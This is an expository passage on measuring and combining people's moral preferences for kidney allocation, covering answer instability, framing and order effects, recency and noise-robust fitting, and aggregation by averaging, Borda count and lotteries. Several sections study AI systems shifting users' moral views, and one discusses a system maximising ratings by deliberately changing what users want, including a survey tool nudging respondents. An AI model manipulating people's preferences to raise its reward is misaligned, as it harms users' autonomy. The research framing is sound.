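Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median of each measure, so "stable" in the table means more stable than the typical participant.

| Answers | Fitted rules | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features at first and relied increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features, then also concentrated on the most important one |
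| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change in their importance |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, and their importance changed considerably |

People who came to rely on one feature may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Their choices would be the same either way, but the explanation affects which of their preferences a system should follow. Asking them may not reveal which explanation is right. Among participants who finished all five sessions, those with stable answers tended to rate more features as influential than their choices suggested, though the difference between groups was borderline.

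The people in the last row are the hardest to interpret. They might have been reconsidering their priorities or judging each case afresh, but random answers would also make the fitted importance of each feature fluctuate. Their measured shift had to rise over time because it adds up the changes between sessions and never subtracts any. They answered faster than the people with unstable answers but stable rules, which is consistent with less careful thought. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone can't show why a person changed.

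### What instability does to a fitted model

Models were much worse at predicting the choices of unstable people. When Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on each participant's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was only 5 points for the pooled GPT-2 model described earlier, but that model made more errors in every group. Part of the 16-point gap is unavoidable, because even a model with perfect weights can't predict when someone will depart from their usual answer.

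To see whether models become outdated, the researchers trained them on one session and tested them on later ones. For the least stable group, errors rose with the number of questions since training. The rise was statistically significant in three of four tests and narrowly missed significance in the fourth, but it was small compared with the gap between groups. For models trained on the first session, the researchers' regression estimated that the error rate rose from about 27 percent after ten questions to 31 percent after two hundred for the least stable people, and from about 15 to 17 percent for the most stable. Over about a week, then, collecting fresh answers would remove only a small part of the error.

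### Do changes of mind last?

Instability also appears outside kidney surveys. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated each sacrifice from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), and rated the same dilemmas again about a week later.

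On average, 14 percent of the 288 people in the analysis crossed the midpoint of the scale on a given dilemma, switching between saying that the person should act and saying that they should not. This share ranged from 8 to 20 percent across dilemmas. The average reversal covered about half of the scale, and more than half of participants reversed their view on at least one dilemma. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, the same as in an earlier study by other researchers.

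A third round, about a week after the second, tested whether people had changed their minds for good reasons, in which case most should have kept their new views. Instead, people who had reversed a judgment once were considerably more likely to do so again. About 16 percent of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind, but they accounted for fewer than a fifth of the reversals. Some people may have forgotten their reasons or never put them into words, but the results suggest that most reversals were not lasting changes of view.

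### Who stayed, and for how long

Many people dropped out of the kidney studies. Of the 1,410 participants in the larger study, 404 completed at least three valid sessions and only 132 completed all five. Those who stayed were probably more conscientious than those who left, and the researchers excluded sessions with a failed attention check. An ordinary one-off survey may therefore contain more erratic answers than these studies suggest.

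The participants were also lay people making choices about invented patients. A transplant surgeon has had years to form a view on waiting time and might have more stable preferences. Someone who knew that a real patient would die as a result of their choice might think harder or hesitate more. Boerstler and colleagues say that doctors and kidney patients could show different amounts of instability, for different reasons.

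The studies cover days or weeks, while a hospital might use the same weights for years. People who become parents, fall ill or lose a relative on the waiting list may change their views much more than anyone did in these experiments. Lapses of attention, however, would not get worse with time. A two-week study is therefore a poor guide to how much weights would change over a decade.

### Order, wording and fatigue

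People may judge a case differently depending on what they saw before it. These *order effects* are widespread in research on moral dilemmas, according to *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*. A common experiment pairs two ways of saving five people from a runaway trolley. Most people approve of diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, but disapprove of pushing a large man into its path. Reversing the order of such a pair often changes people's judgments of one or both cases.

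Randomising the order stops it from biasing everyone in the same direction, but it can still affect each person's answers. In the kidney studies, the layout of a repeated case changed between showings, which may explain part of the measured instability. Every repeated case appeared twice per session, so Keswani and colleagues could check how much of the instability arises only between sessions. If people changed their answers as often within a session as between sessions, a change of values would be an unlikely explanation. The published stability figures combine within-session and between-session comparisons.

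Wording also affects moral judgments, though perhaps less than individual experiments suggest. McDonald et al. (2021) combined 146 experiments, with nearly 50,000 participants, on the effect of describing the same outcome positively or negatively, such as by stating how many people a policy would save or how many would die under it. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, but it fell to 0.22 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. With an effect of 0.22, a random person who saw one wording would give a higher rating than a random person who saw the other about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if wording made no difference.

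Most experiments on moral framing show each wording to a different group, so they don't reveal how many individuals would change their answer. If 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other approve of a policy, the wording might have moved 10 percent of people in one direction, or 30 percent in one direction and 20 percent in the other. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that researchers need to show both versions to the same people.

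The type of question can even reverse a ranking. In six studies with 719 people, *Moral preference reversals* compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they judged the actions separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they saw both together. One likely reason is that the number of people saved is hard to evaluate alone but easy to compare side by side. Pairwise kidney questions always show the patients side by side, so people answering them may give more weight to numerical features, such as life-years, than they would if they assessed one patient at a time.

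*Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* found something similar in three studies with 500 people, who judged pairs of treatments. One treatment was more effective, and the other gave patients a better quality of life. People put effectiveness first more often in a *matching* task, where they supply the value that would make two options equal, than when they chose between the treatments or rated them. If a researcher asks how many extra life-years would make up for having one fewer dependent, the answer might be quite different from the exchange rate implied by the same person's choices, and neither is obviously correct.

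Long surveys also tire people. Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) estimated from pilot tests for another kidney study, *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, that online participants could concentrate on 20 to 30 pairs of patients, and they limited their main surveys to 20. The stability studies used 60 pairs per session. Attention checks catch people who have stopped reading, but not people who read everything and consider only half of it. Researchers could look for this partial attention by comparing how stable people's choices are early and late in a session.

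### Feedback and advice from AI

A person's answers may also change after a computer describes their values to them. Chan and colleagues tested this with fake feedback. Participants chose between kidney patients with a longer life expectancy and patients with more dependents. Some first read that an AI model had found they cared more about one of these features, but the researchers had assigned the statement at random.

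In the first of three studies, 91 people made ten choices, read the feedback and then made the same ten choices again. The feedback had no detectable effect. In the second, 322 people read the feedback before making any choices. Those told that they cared more about life expectancy favoured it in 56 percent of their choices, compared with 45 percent in a group that received no feedback. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, even though the researchers tested only for a change in the expected direction. Statements about dependents had no clear effect.

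The third study, with 369 people, attributed some of the statements to "expert psychologists". People favoured life expectancy in 40 percent of choices without feedback, 45 percent after the AI statement and 60 percent after the psychologists' statement. Only the 60 percent figure differed significantly from the one without feedback. Together, the three studies are weak evidence that labelling a statement as an AI's influences people, and better evidence that labelling it as a supposed expert's does.

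The result is relevant to tools that show people a running summary of their values, as the program in *From Weights to Words* did. If the summary is wrong but the user starts to act on it, later choices will seem to confirm it. This risk may be smaller once people have made several choices, since those who had already made ten in the first of the three studies were not swayed. A researcher could also show the summary only after the last question.

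Chatbots go further than these one-line statements by giving arguments. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found in two studies with 1,925 people that ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as expert advice did, although some decisions were resistant. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants judged two trolley dilemmas and then read a language model's argument against their answer. About 32 percent reversed their judgment about flipping the switch, and 37 percent reversed theirs about pushing someone off a footbridge. Some would probably have changed their minds anyway, but only about 10 percent of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants reversed their view on the footbridge case after a week. The 2026 study did not test arguments attributed to a human, so the arguments themselves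 may have mattered more than their source.

Conversations with a chatbot may have longer-lasting effects. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two chatbots, one arguing from moral rules and the other from overall consequences. The researchers used people's answers to score their inclination to follow rules and, separately, their inclination to maximise good outcomes. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rules score and 0.98 on the outcomes score. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

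Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that participants had absorbed the principles. But the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so participants may partly have remembered their earlier conclusions. Memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in a second experiment the chatbots also affected how people evaluated social and political policies.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also reports shifts that lasted two weeks, in a study of 53 young adults. Participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. On average, high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4, while ratings of acts that participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed. Participants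 found the two chatbots equally convincing.

Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle on a second attempt even if nobody argues, and this chatbot pushed people in the same direction. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this out as the explanation for the shift. The neutral conversations are a poor check, because ratings of the acts in those conversations started at an average of 5.6 and had little room to drift towards the midpoint. A more convincing test would randomly assign the direction of the argument, so that the chatbot sometimes pushed people further from the middle.

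## Which of a person's preferences to follow

Maya and Joel answer the same kidney question in each of five sessions. Maya chooses A, A, B, B, B and Joel chooses A, B, B, A, B. Both choose Patient B 60 percent of the time, but Maya seems to have changed her mind, while Joel seems to be wavering.

Five answers are too few to tell which is true. Two As and three Bs can come in ten orders, all equally likely if someone has the same chance of choosing B every time. Two of those orders (AABBB and BBBAA) contain a single switch, so a fifth of the people who split this way through wavering would look as if they had changed their minds. Conversely, Joel might have switched to B for good after the first session and misread the question in the fourth. With hundreds of participants, a researcher could check whether more than a fifth of such splits contain a single switch. That would suggest that some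 people had changed their minds, but it wouldn't show which ones.

### Five candidates

One reason to follow a person's *first answer* is that the survey has had little chance to influence it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them, so later answers may partly be a product of the survey. People also sometimes want their earlier wishes to bind them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to order fast food. But few survey respondents have thought about kidney allocation before, so their first answer may be little more than a guess.

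Following the *latest answer* respects people's right to change their minds, but it makes the result depend on when the study stops. Joel's latest answer is B, but it would have been A if the study had ended one session earlier.

Averaging a person's answers cancels out random mistakes, but if the person has changed their mind, the average may describe a view they never held. Suppose Maya valued a dependent at two life-years in the first two sessions and at ten in the other three. Her average is 6.8, which would give the wrong answer to some questions at every point in the study. Incompatible moral judgments about the same act in the same circumstances can't both be correct. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that without an independent way to tell which is wrong, we have reason to distrust both. If so, perhaps some of a person's answers should not guide a system at all.

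The *answer after reflection* should contain fewer careless errors, but it depends on how people reflect. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) asked some participants to think of reasons that would justify their answers to moral dilemmas and others to go with their gut reaction. In all three experiments, thinking about reasons made people's answers depend more on moral norms, such as the norm against killing, but had no reproducible effect on how much they depended on consequences. Time spent thinking doesn't explain the difference, which also appeared in the third experiment when the comparison group had stopped to think about their intuitions. Two researchers who both ask for "careful reflection" could therefore end up with different weights.

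Finally, a researcher can show people their conflicting answers and use the *answer they endorse*. This lets people say which answer was a mistake. The main worry is that they will take the question as a hint that they ought to be consistent.

### Showing people their inconsistencies

Economists have tested this approach on choices about money. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) had 596 students choose between hypothetical retirement investments of varying risk. They then showed the students pairs of their own choices and let them keep both, change one or switch both. About half of the pairs conflicted, such as picking the safer investment under one description and the riskier one under an equivalent description. The researchers included the consistent pairs to measure how often people change an answer just because someone asks about it.

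The 237 students who came back for a second round two to four weeks later revised inconsistent choices 46 percent of the time and consistent ones only 1.9 percent of the time. They were clearly not changing every choice the researchers pointed to, though some may still have guessed which pairs were "wrong". By the end, inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 percent of the possible cases. The estimated random error in the students' choices fell by 70 percent, while their average attitude to risk showed no systematic change, so reconsidering seems mainly to have removed noise.

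People don't treat every inconsistency as a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let participants endorse general rules for their choices, had them choose between lotteries, and then showed them where they had broken the rules. Many revised their choices to fit. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the results for each rule, comparing these revisions with revisions made to fit deliberately perverse rules. The difference between the two was robust for only two of the six rules: that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, and that removing an option nobody chose shouldn't change the choice. Bayle and colleagues suspect that violations of the other rules are too complicated for people to recognise.

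People can easily see that two different answers to the same kidney question are inconsistent, so the method should suit repeated cases. But these experiments concerned money, and someone torn between two patients may not regard either answer as a mistake.

### Matching the method to the cause

Keswani and colleagues argue that the right technical remedy depends on why someone's answers changed. If the person has adopted a new view, recent answers should count for more. *Recency weighting* does this by shrinking the influence of each answer as it ages. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) applies it to a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which scores can change over time. With one question per session, the computer maximises

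weighted log-likelihood = sum over all answers of γ^(sessions since the answer) × ln P(chosen patient over rejected patient)

where γ is between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, all answers count equally and the ordinary model returns.

With γ at 0.5, each session counts half as much as the next, so the five sessions have weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Maya's three Bs add up to 28 out of 31, which raises B's share from 60 to about 90 percent. Joel's add up to 22 out of 31, or 71 percent.

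If Maya has changed her mind, 90 percent is a better summary of her view than 60. Joel's increase may be an accident of timing, since the same formula would have put B at 40 percent after four sessions. Discounting also loses information. With γ at 0.5, averaging over even an unlimited number of sessions reduces random error no more than averaging three equally weighted ones.

When a person's views are still shifting, it may help to ask more questions before relying on the answers. *PEARL* (2026) tests a learning method on users whose preferences are artificially shifted. For 75 percent of them, preferences change rapidly over three rounds and then stay fixed. Every method's results got worse during the change. The PEARL method, which spent more of that period exploring what users wanted, overtook a "greedy" method in the fourth round and was 3.6 points ahead by the tenth.

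If a person's view is stable but they make random mistakes, *noise-robust fitting* is a better choice. A simple version assumes that people give the opposite of their intended answer with some small probability *s*:

P(answer is A) = (1 − *s*) × P(A over B) + *s* × (1 − P(A over B))

Suppose the weights imply only a 0.1 percent chance that someone would choose A, and they choose it anyway. An ordinary model may have to change the weights a lot to fit this answer. With *s* at 5 percent, the probability of the answer is about 5 percent, so the model can treat it as a slip and barely change the weights. But the model can also mistake a real change of view for a slip. If Maya had switched one session later, giving AAABB, her new view would be in the minority and the model might treat it as the mistake.

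Some people may still be working out what they think. Keswani and colleagues point to models that represent this learning and are meant to estimate the preferences a person will eventually settle on. Such a model might treat early answers as rough guesses that improve with practice. It has to assume that people are heading towards a settled view, and that a simpler pattern of answers late in the study reflects clearer thinking rather than fatigue.

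Choices alone rarely show why a person's answer changed, so the remaining option is to go back and ask them. This takes time, but it is the only one of these methods that can collect evidence about the cause.

### When a system can change what people want

A system that interacts with people over a long period can influence the preferences it is supposed to follow. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories and rates the experience at −100. Seeing them makes him a believer, and he rates each later exposure at +100. A system designed to maximise the sum of Bob's ratings will therefore convert him if it has at least three rounds, because the later ratings outweigh the first.

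Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple setting with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the person's average long-run rating would be higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change, because any loss in ratings from changing the person is temporary, while the higher ratings continue indefinitely.

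A survey tool trained to maximise the accuracy of its later predictions could have a similar incentive. Models predict people's choices more accurately when people rely on few features, so the tool could improve its results by nudging respondents to consider only dependents.

Carroll and colleagues find a flaw in all eight objectives they examine, so choosing a better one is not a simple remedy. In one of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one.

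| Objective | What the system tries to satisfy | Appeal | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at each moment | The person living through the moment judges it | The system creates preferences that are easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The preferences they end up with | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation pays even in a single step |
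| Initial reward | The preferences they started with | Changing the person seems to bring no benefit | Early views become locked in, or Derek is pushed into a life he hates |
| Natural shifts | The preferences they would have had without the system | It allows for ordinary personal growth | The system can't aim for anything better than that growth, and may still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Preferences at each moment, without altering how they develop | It rules out influence | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
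| Myopic reward | Preferences at the next step only | The system doesn't plan to reshape later preferences | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that designers consider correct | It can ignore distorted preferences | Designers have to decide which set is correct, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could come to have, each at least as well as inaction would | No version of the person is worse off | Inaction may be the only option that qualifies |

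Kanwal and Tran object that the last objective would often recommend doing nothing, even though some influence is natural and unavoidable. They would let a system influence people within limits on, for example, how far it may shift their beliefs and how much conflict it may create between their short-term wants and deeper values. They also want people to endorse the outcome according to the preferences they have at the end. A thoroughly manipulated person would do so, so this test can work only alongside a separate limit on manipulation.

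We can't tell from the numbers in Bob's example whether the influence is wrong. Every rating can stay the same if we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that he dislikes at first and later loves. To distinguish manipulation from education, a designer needs to know more about how the change happened.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Suppose Maya switched to the patient who had waited longer because she had learned how dangerous long-term dialysis is. The system should follow her new answer because it is better informed. If she switched because she was tired and had stopped reading the other features, the system should ignore the change. If a chatbot with a hidden aim persuaded her to switch, her new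 answer may be sincere but still a poor guide to what she would think if she knew about that aim.

A lasting change isn't necessarily legitimate, since the chatbot-induced shifts that Teng and colleagues measured also lasted. Participants had liked the persuasive chatbot about as much as the neutral one. Later regret is a more useful sign that a change was illegitimate, but it misses many cases. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with language models, gives instructions for distinguishing "value distortion" from legitimate development. Signs of distortion include feeling "talked into" a moral position or resenting having deferred to the AI, and the user must explicitly connect the regret to the AI's influence. This avoids treating every change of mind as manipulation, but it excludes people whom an AI manipulates so successfully that they never regret it.

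Any such test involves moral judgments, and whoever makes them is partly choosing the weights. For example, a respondent might stop penalising patients for past crimes after a long conversation with a former prisoner. One designer might say that the respondent has learned what punishment does to people, while another might say that sympathy for one person has biased the respondent. The designers may agree on every fact about the conversation and still disagree about whether the new weight should count.

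Designers can limit this power by writing down the criteria before they see how people's answers change, and by applying them equally whether or not they welcome the change. They can also begin with the least controversial grounds for exclusion, such as false information or a failed attention check. Participants should be able to contest a decision to disregard their new view.

### Whether asking for reasons helps

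Keswani and colleagues want researchers to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. An explanation such as "I misread the waiting times" would be useful. Other explanations deserve more caution, because people can defend views they don't hold. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* reports an experiment in which a survey secretly reversed two of the moral positions people had just taken. When participants reviewed their answers, 69 percent missed at least one reversal, and people often argued for the opposite of their original view. A fluent argument for a choice is therefore weak evidence that the person had settled on it, or that the argument explains why they made it.

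Ng and colleagues found that considering reasons before answering can change people's answers. But they cite earlier experiments by Stanley and colleagues in which evaluating reasons after a decision rarely changed it, even when the reasons opposed it. Researchers who want to record a choice without influencing it should therefore ask for reasons afterwards.

They can then test the explanation on new cases. If Maya says she now cares more about waiting time, she should also favour patients with long waits in pairs she hasn't seen before. If she doesn't, her explanation probably doesn't describe a general change in her weights.

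### A protocol for asking again

A study that needs one set of weights per person could combine these methods as follows.

1. Spread the questions over at least three days, and repeat some easy and some difficult cases both within and between sessions. Use the reversals within a session to estimate random error.
2. Fit one model with fixed weights and occasional slips, and another in which the weights can change. Use the fixed weights unless the changing ones clearly predict held-out answers better.
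3. Show people some of their conflicting answers, mixed with an equal number of consistent ones. Let them keep both answers, change either or both, or say that they can't decide. Don't reveal which answer is newer or what the model predicts.
4. Afterwards, ask what made the difference, with options such as new information, further thought, a misreading, tiredness, advice from a person or an AI, and "I don't know".
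5. A week or two later, test the endorsed view on new pairs of patients. If it holds up and the change meets the criteria set in advance, reduce the weight of the older answers or drop them. If the person reports a slip, correct that answer and keep the rest.
6. Repeat a short version every year or so, and whenever the relevant medical facts change. Keep the old weights, so that others can see what changed and why.

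If Maya endorses B, mentions what she learned about dialysis and favours patients with long waits in the new pairs, her first two answers should no longer count. If Joel says he can't decide, the system shouldn't turn his 60 percent into a firm preference for B. It could treat the two patients as nearly tied for him and leave the choice to a tie-breaking rule or a human.

Since the protocol could itself push people towards consistency, a randomly chosen group should answer the same questions without seeing their conflicting answers. If the two groups' average weights differ widely, the procedure is changing people's views as well as measuring them.

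## Combining the weights of many people

A hospital can follow only one rule, so even if it has measured each person's weights perfectly, it still has to combine them. How it combines them can change who gets the kidney. Suppose Patient A is one unit better than Patient B on life-years but two units worse on dependents, and three people weigh these features differently.

| Person | Weight on life-years | Weight on dependents | A's score minus B's | Choice |
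|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | A |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | A |
| Carl | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1.7 | B |
| Average weights | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | B |

A majority vote picks A, but averaging the weights picks B because Carl's preference for B is stronger than Ana's and Ben's preferences for A combined. A majority vote counts each person's choice equally, however strong their preference.

Averaging assumes that a point means the same thing for everyone, which is doubtful because erratic answers shrink all of a person's fitted weights. If Carl had the same priorities but answered less consistently, his weights might be 0.05 and 0.45. His score difference would then be −0.85, and the average would favour A. Researchers can avoid this by rescaling each person's weights to add up to 1, as in the heart-transplant study, but rescaling assumes that everyone cares equally about the decision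 overall.

### A vote by simulated people

An early large-scale system for combining moral judgments came from Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They used about 18 million choices that 1.3 million people had made about driverless-car dilemmas on the Moral Machine website. The system has four steps:

1. Collect each person's pairwise comparisons.
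2. Fit a separate set of weights to each person's answers, using a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model in which errors follow an ordinary bell curve.
3. Average everyone's weights to get a single summary model.
4. When a new dilemma comes up, use the summary model to simulate how voters would rank the options, and apply a voting rule.

The fourth step holds an election among simulated voters, who are all copies of the average of the 1.3 million people with random errors added. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that with voters like these, most common voting rules select the option with the highest average score, so the car can skip the election and compare scores. The voting rules agree because averaging has already removed the disagreements between people. With Ana, Ben and Carl, the system would pick B.

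To see how much the averaging mattered, the researchers also drew participants at random, used each one's individual model to rank the options, and combined the rankings in a vote. The summary model chose the same winner as the vote in 98.2 percent of test dilemmas with two options and 95.1 percent of those with ten. Conflicts like the one between Ana, Ben and Carl therefore seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data.

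That test can't show whether the individual models were right, and each model's 23 weights were estimated from about 14 answers. In a simulation with 20 features and 20 voters, models fitted to 30 answers per voter picked the correct winner only 74.6 percent of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across many voters. Their simulations with ten features give this some support, since doubling the voters from 20 to 40 raised accuracy from 84.3 to 89.3 percent.

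### Food donations in Pittsburgh

WeBuildAI, a project by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, applied a similar approach with people who had a stake in the outcome. The nonprofit 412 Food Rescue decides which of several hundred organisations, such as food pantries, receives each donation. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteer drivers and employees. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom worked on the project, many voters answered up to 100 comparisons, and the voters' models predicted about 90 percent of comparisons correctly.

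WeBuildAI kept the individual models separate until the final decision. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes how each stakeholder's model ranked the options and a *Borda count* combined the rankings. With *m* options, a voter's favourite gets *m* − 1 points, the next gets *m* − 2, and so on down to zero for the last. The option with the most points wins. Since only the order matters, nobody gains influence by having larger weights.

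The drawback is that an option's points depend on the other options on the list. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example with five options, in which half the voters rank them *x*, *u*, *v*, *y*, *w* and the other half rank them *y*, *w*, *x*, *u*, *v*. For one voter of each kind, *x* gets 4 + 2 = 6 points and *y* gets 1 + 4 = 5, so *x* wins. Without *u* and *v*, *y* beats *x* by 3 points to 2, although nobody has changed their mind. A food pantry could therefore lose a donation because two others had closed for the day. This can't happen with average weights, which give each option a score that doesn't depend on the others.

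### What a pooled model doesn't see

Researchers can end up using a Borda count without choosing to. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines *hidden context* as anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the model. When a researcher pools everyone's answers, the hidden context includes who gave each one. The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks the options by their average chance of winning a comparison, which is equivalent to a Borda count.

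For example, suppose three of five respondents rank three patients A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A.

| Comparison | Share choosing the first patient |
|---|---|
| A or B | 60% |
| A or C | 60% |
| B or C | 100% |

A wins both of its comparisons, with an average of 60 percent. B loses to A but beats C unanimously, so its average is 70 percent. The model gives B the highest score because the best-fitting scores predict the same total number of wins for each patient as the data contain, so a patient with more wins gets a higher score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head.

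The proof assumes unlimited data, equal coverage of all pairs and a separate score for each option. It therefore applies more directly to the scores that Freedman and colleagues gave their eight kidney profiles than to weights on features.

A Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. In the example, the three respondents who prefer A could claim to rank C above B. A would then win with 6 points, against 5 for C and 4 for B.

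Hidden context can hurt a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and learns from its users' feedback. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. Suppose 80 percent of users lose 1 point from seeing the information and 20 percent gain 20 points. Users would then gain 3.2 points on average from seeing it, but four out of five would choose an answer that left it out.

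More answers of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can determine from anonymous comparisons which option is best on average, because the answers don't show how much each person cares. Their *distributional preference learning* at least makes it possible to detect that information is missing. It gives each option a range of scores instead of a single one, with a wide range where people's answers conflict.

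The researchers tested this on comparisons of chatbot replies, where some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text of the replies explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 percent for the harmlessness data. When they mixed the two datasets without labeling which was which, the figure fell to 53 percent. A hospital could use a similar warning to refer contested cases to a committee, though the warning wouldn't show what people disagree about.

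### How minorities fare

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied what averaging does to a minority. Their model has two groups, and everyone within a group has the same weights. It represents each group's weights as an arrow of length 1, so both groups' preferences are equally strong. The wider the angle between the arrows, the more often the groups disagree. If the minority makes up a share α of the population and the angle is θ, the average arrow lies at an angle φ from the majority's, where

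tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

The minority wins a share φ/θ of the disputed cases. For a minority of 30 percent, this gives the following results.

| Share of cases on which the groups disagree | Share of disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| One third | 28% |
| One half | 26% |
| Five sixths | 13% |

The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and the shortfall is largest when the groups disagree most. But minorities still do better under averaging than under a majority vote on each case, where they would win nothing. Taking the median weight on each feature, which Feffer and colleagues also consider, would be as bad for them as a majority vote.

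These figures assume that everyone reports their weights honestly. Suppose the majority cares only about life-years, with weights of (1, 0), and a 30 percent minority cares only about dependents, (0, 1). The honest average is (0.7, 0.3). If the majority instead reports (0.90, −0.43), as though dependents counted against a patient, the average weight on dependents becomes 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, which is about zero. The combined rule then depends almost entirely on life-years, as the majority wants.

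Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can cancel out the minority in this way, whatever the minority reports. In any equilibrium, where neither group could do better by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. When the groups are nearly equal in size and almost completely opposed, there may be no equilibrium, so each group would keep having a reason to change its report.

Paid survey participants seem unlikely to do this. They have no stake in who gets a kidney, and they would have to know what everyone else thinks and work out which answers produce the weights they want. Strategic answers are a more serious concern in projects like WeBuildAI, where some of the voters represent organisations that receive the food. Using a Borda count instead of averaging doesn't necessarily help, as the lie about C and B shows.

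### Lotteries and limits on harm

One way to remove the incentive to lie is a *random dictatorship*, which picks one person at random and follows their weights. Lying can only hurt the person who does it, because their answers matter only if they are picked. A 30 percent minority would also win 30 percent of disputes on average. Critics object that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone who isn't picked. For example, whether a patient gets a kidney could depend on whose weights the lottery selects.

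*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) applies a related idea in a follow-up to the kidney-exchange study. The original algorithm broke ties with one pooled score per patient profile, so it always favoured the most popular profile, even though some respondents had preferred others. Freedman used the same survey answers to estimate the distribution of weights across people. Whenever a patient and donor join the exchange, the new algorithm draws a random set of weights from this distribution and uses it to score the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. The weights don't represent the donor's own views, and the algorithm still uses them only to break ties.

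In 50 simulations of five years each, all three versions of the algorithm matched about 62 percent of patients. Freedman measured how each recipient's profile ranked, from 1 (highest) to 8, under the weights drawn for that donation. The median rank was 3.24 with the new algorithm's varied weights, 3.66 with the pooled scores and 4.06 when all patients counted equally. The new algorithm had an advantage in this test because it was judged by the same weights it had used to choose recipients. The pooled version matched nearly all the patients who had the most popular profile. The new version spread transplants more evenly across profiles, though less evenly than the version that counted all patients equally.

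Lotteries can do badly when a few people care far more than everyone else. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that there is no limit to how far a random dictatorship can fall short of the best average result. They also propose *harm-bounded* rules, which maximise the average benefit provided nobody falls below a chosen floor. One possible floor is what a person would get if a coin flip settled every case. For a single choice between two patients, only the coin flip itself would protect Ana, Ben and Carl equally. Over many cases, though, gains on some can balance Carl's losses on others.

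Wojtowicz and colleagues compared these methods using real choices about kidneys, food donations, driverless cars and chatbot replies. In the chatbot data from 2,387 people, averaging, pooled fitting and random dictatorship all left some people worse off than coin flips would have. Setting a floor on each person's benefit prevented this but lowered the average benefit, mainly because accommodating a few people's preferences reduced the benefit to others.

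In the kidney and food data, people's preferences differed mostly in strength rather than direction, and a random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the possible benefit. The three-person example may therefore exaggerate how much the method matters for kidneys. But Wojtowicz and colleagues measured strength with Bradley-Terry weights, so some of the people who seemed to care more may just have answered more consistently.

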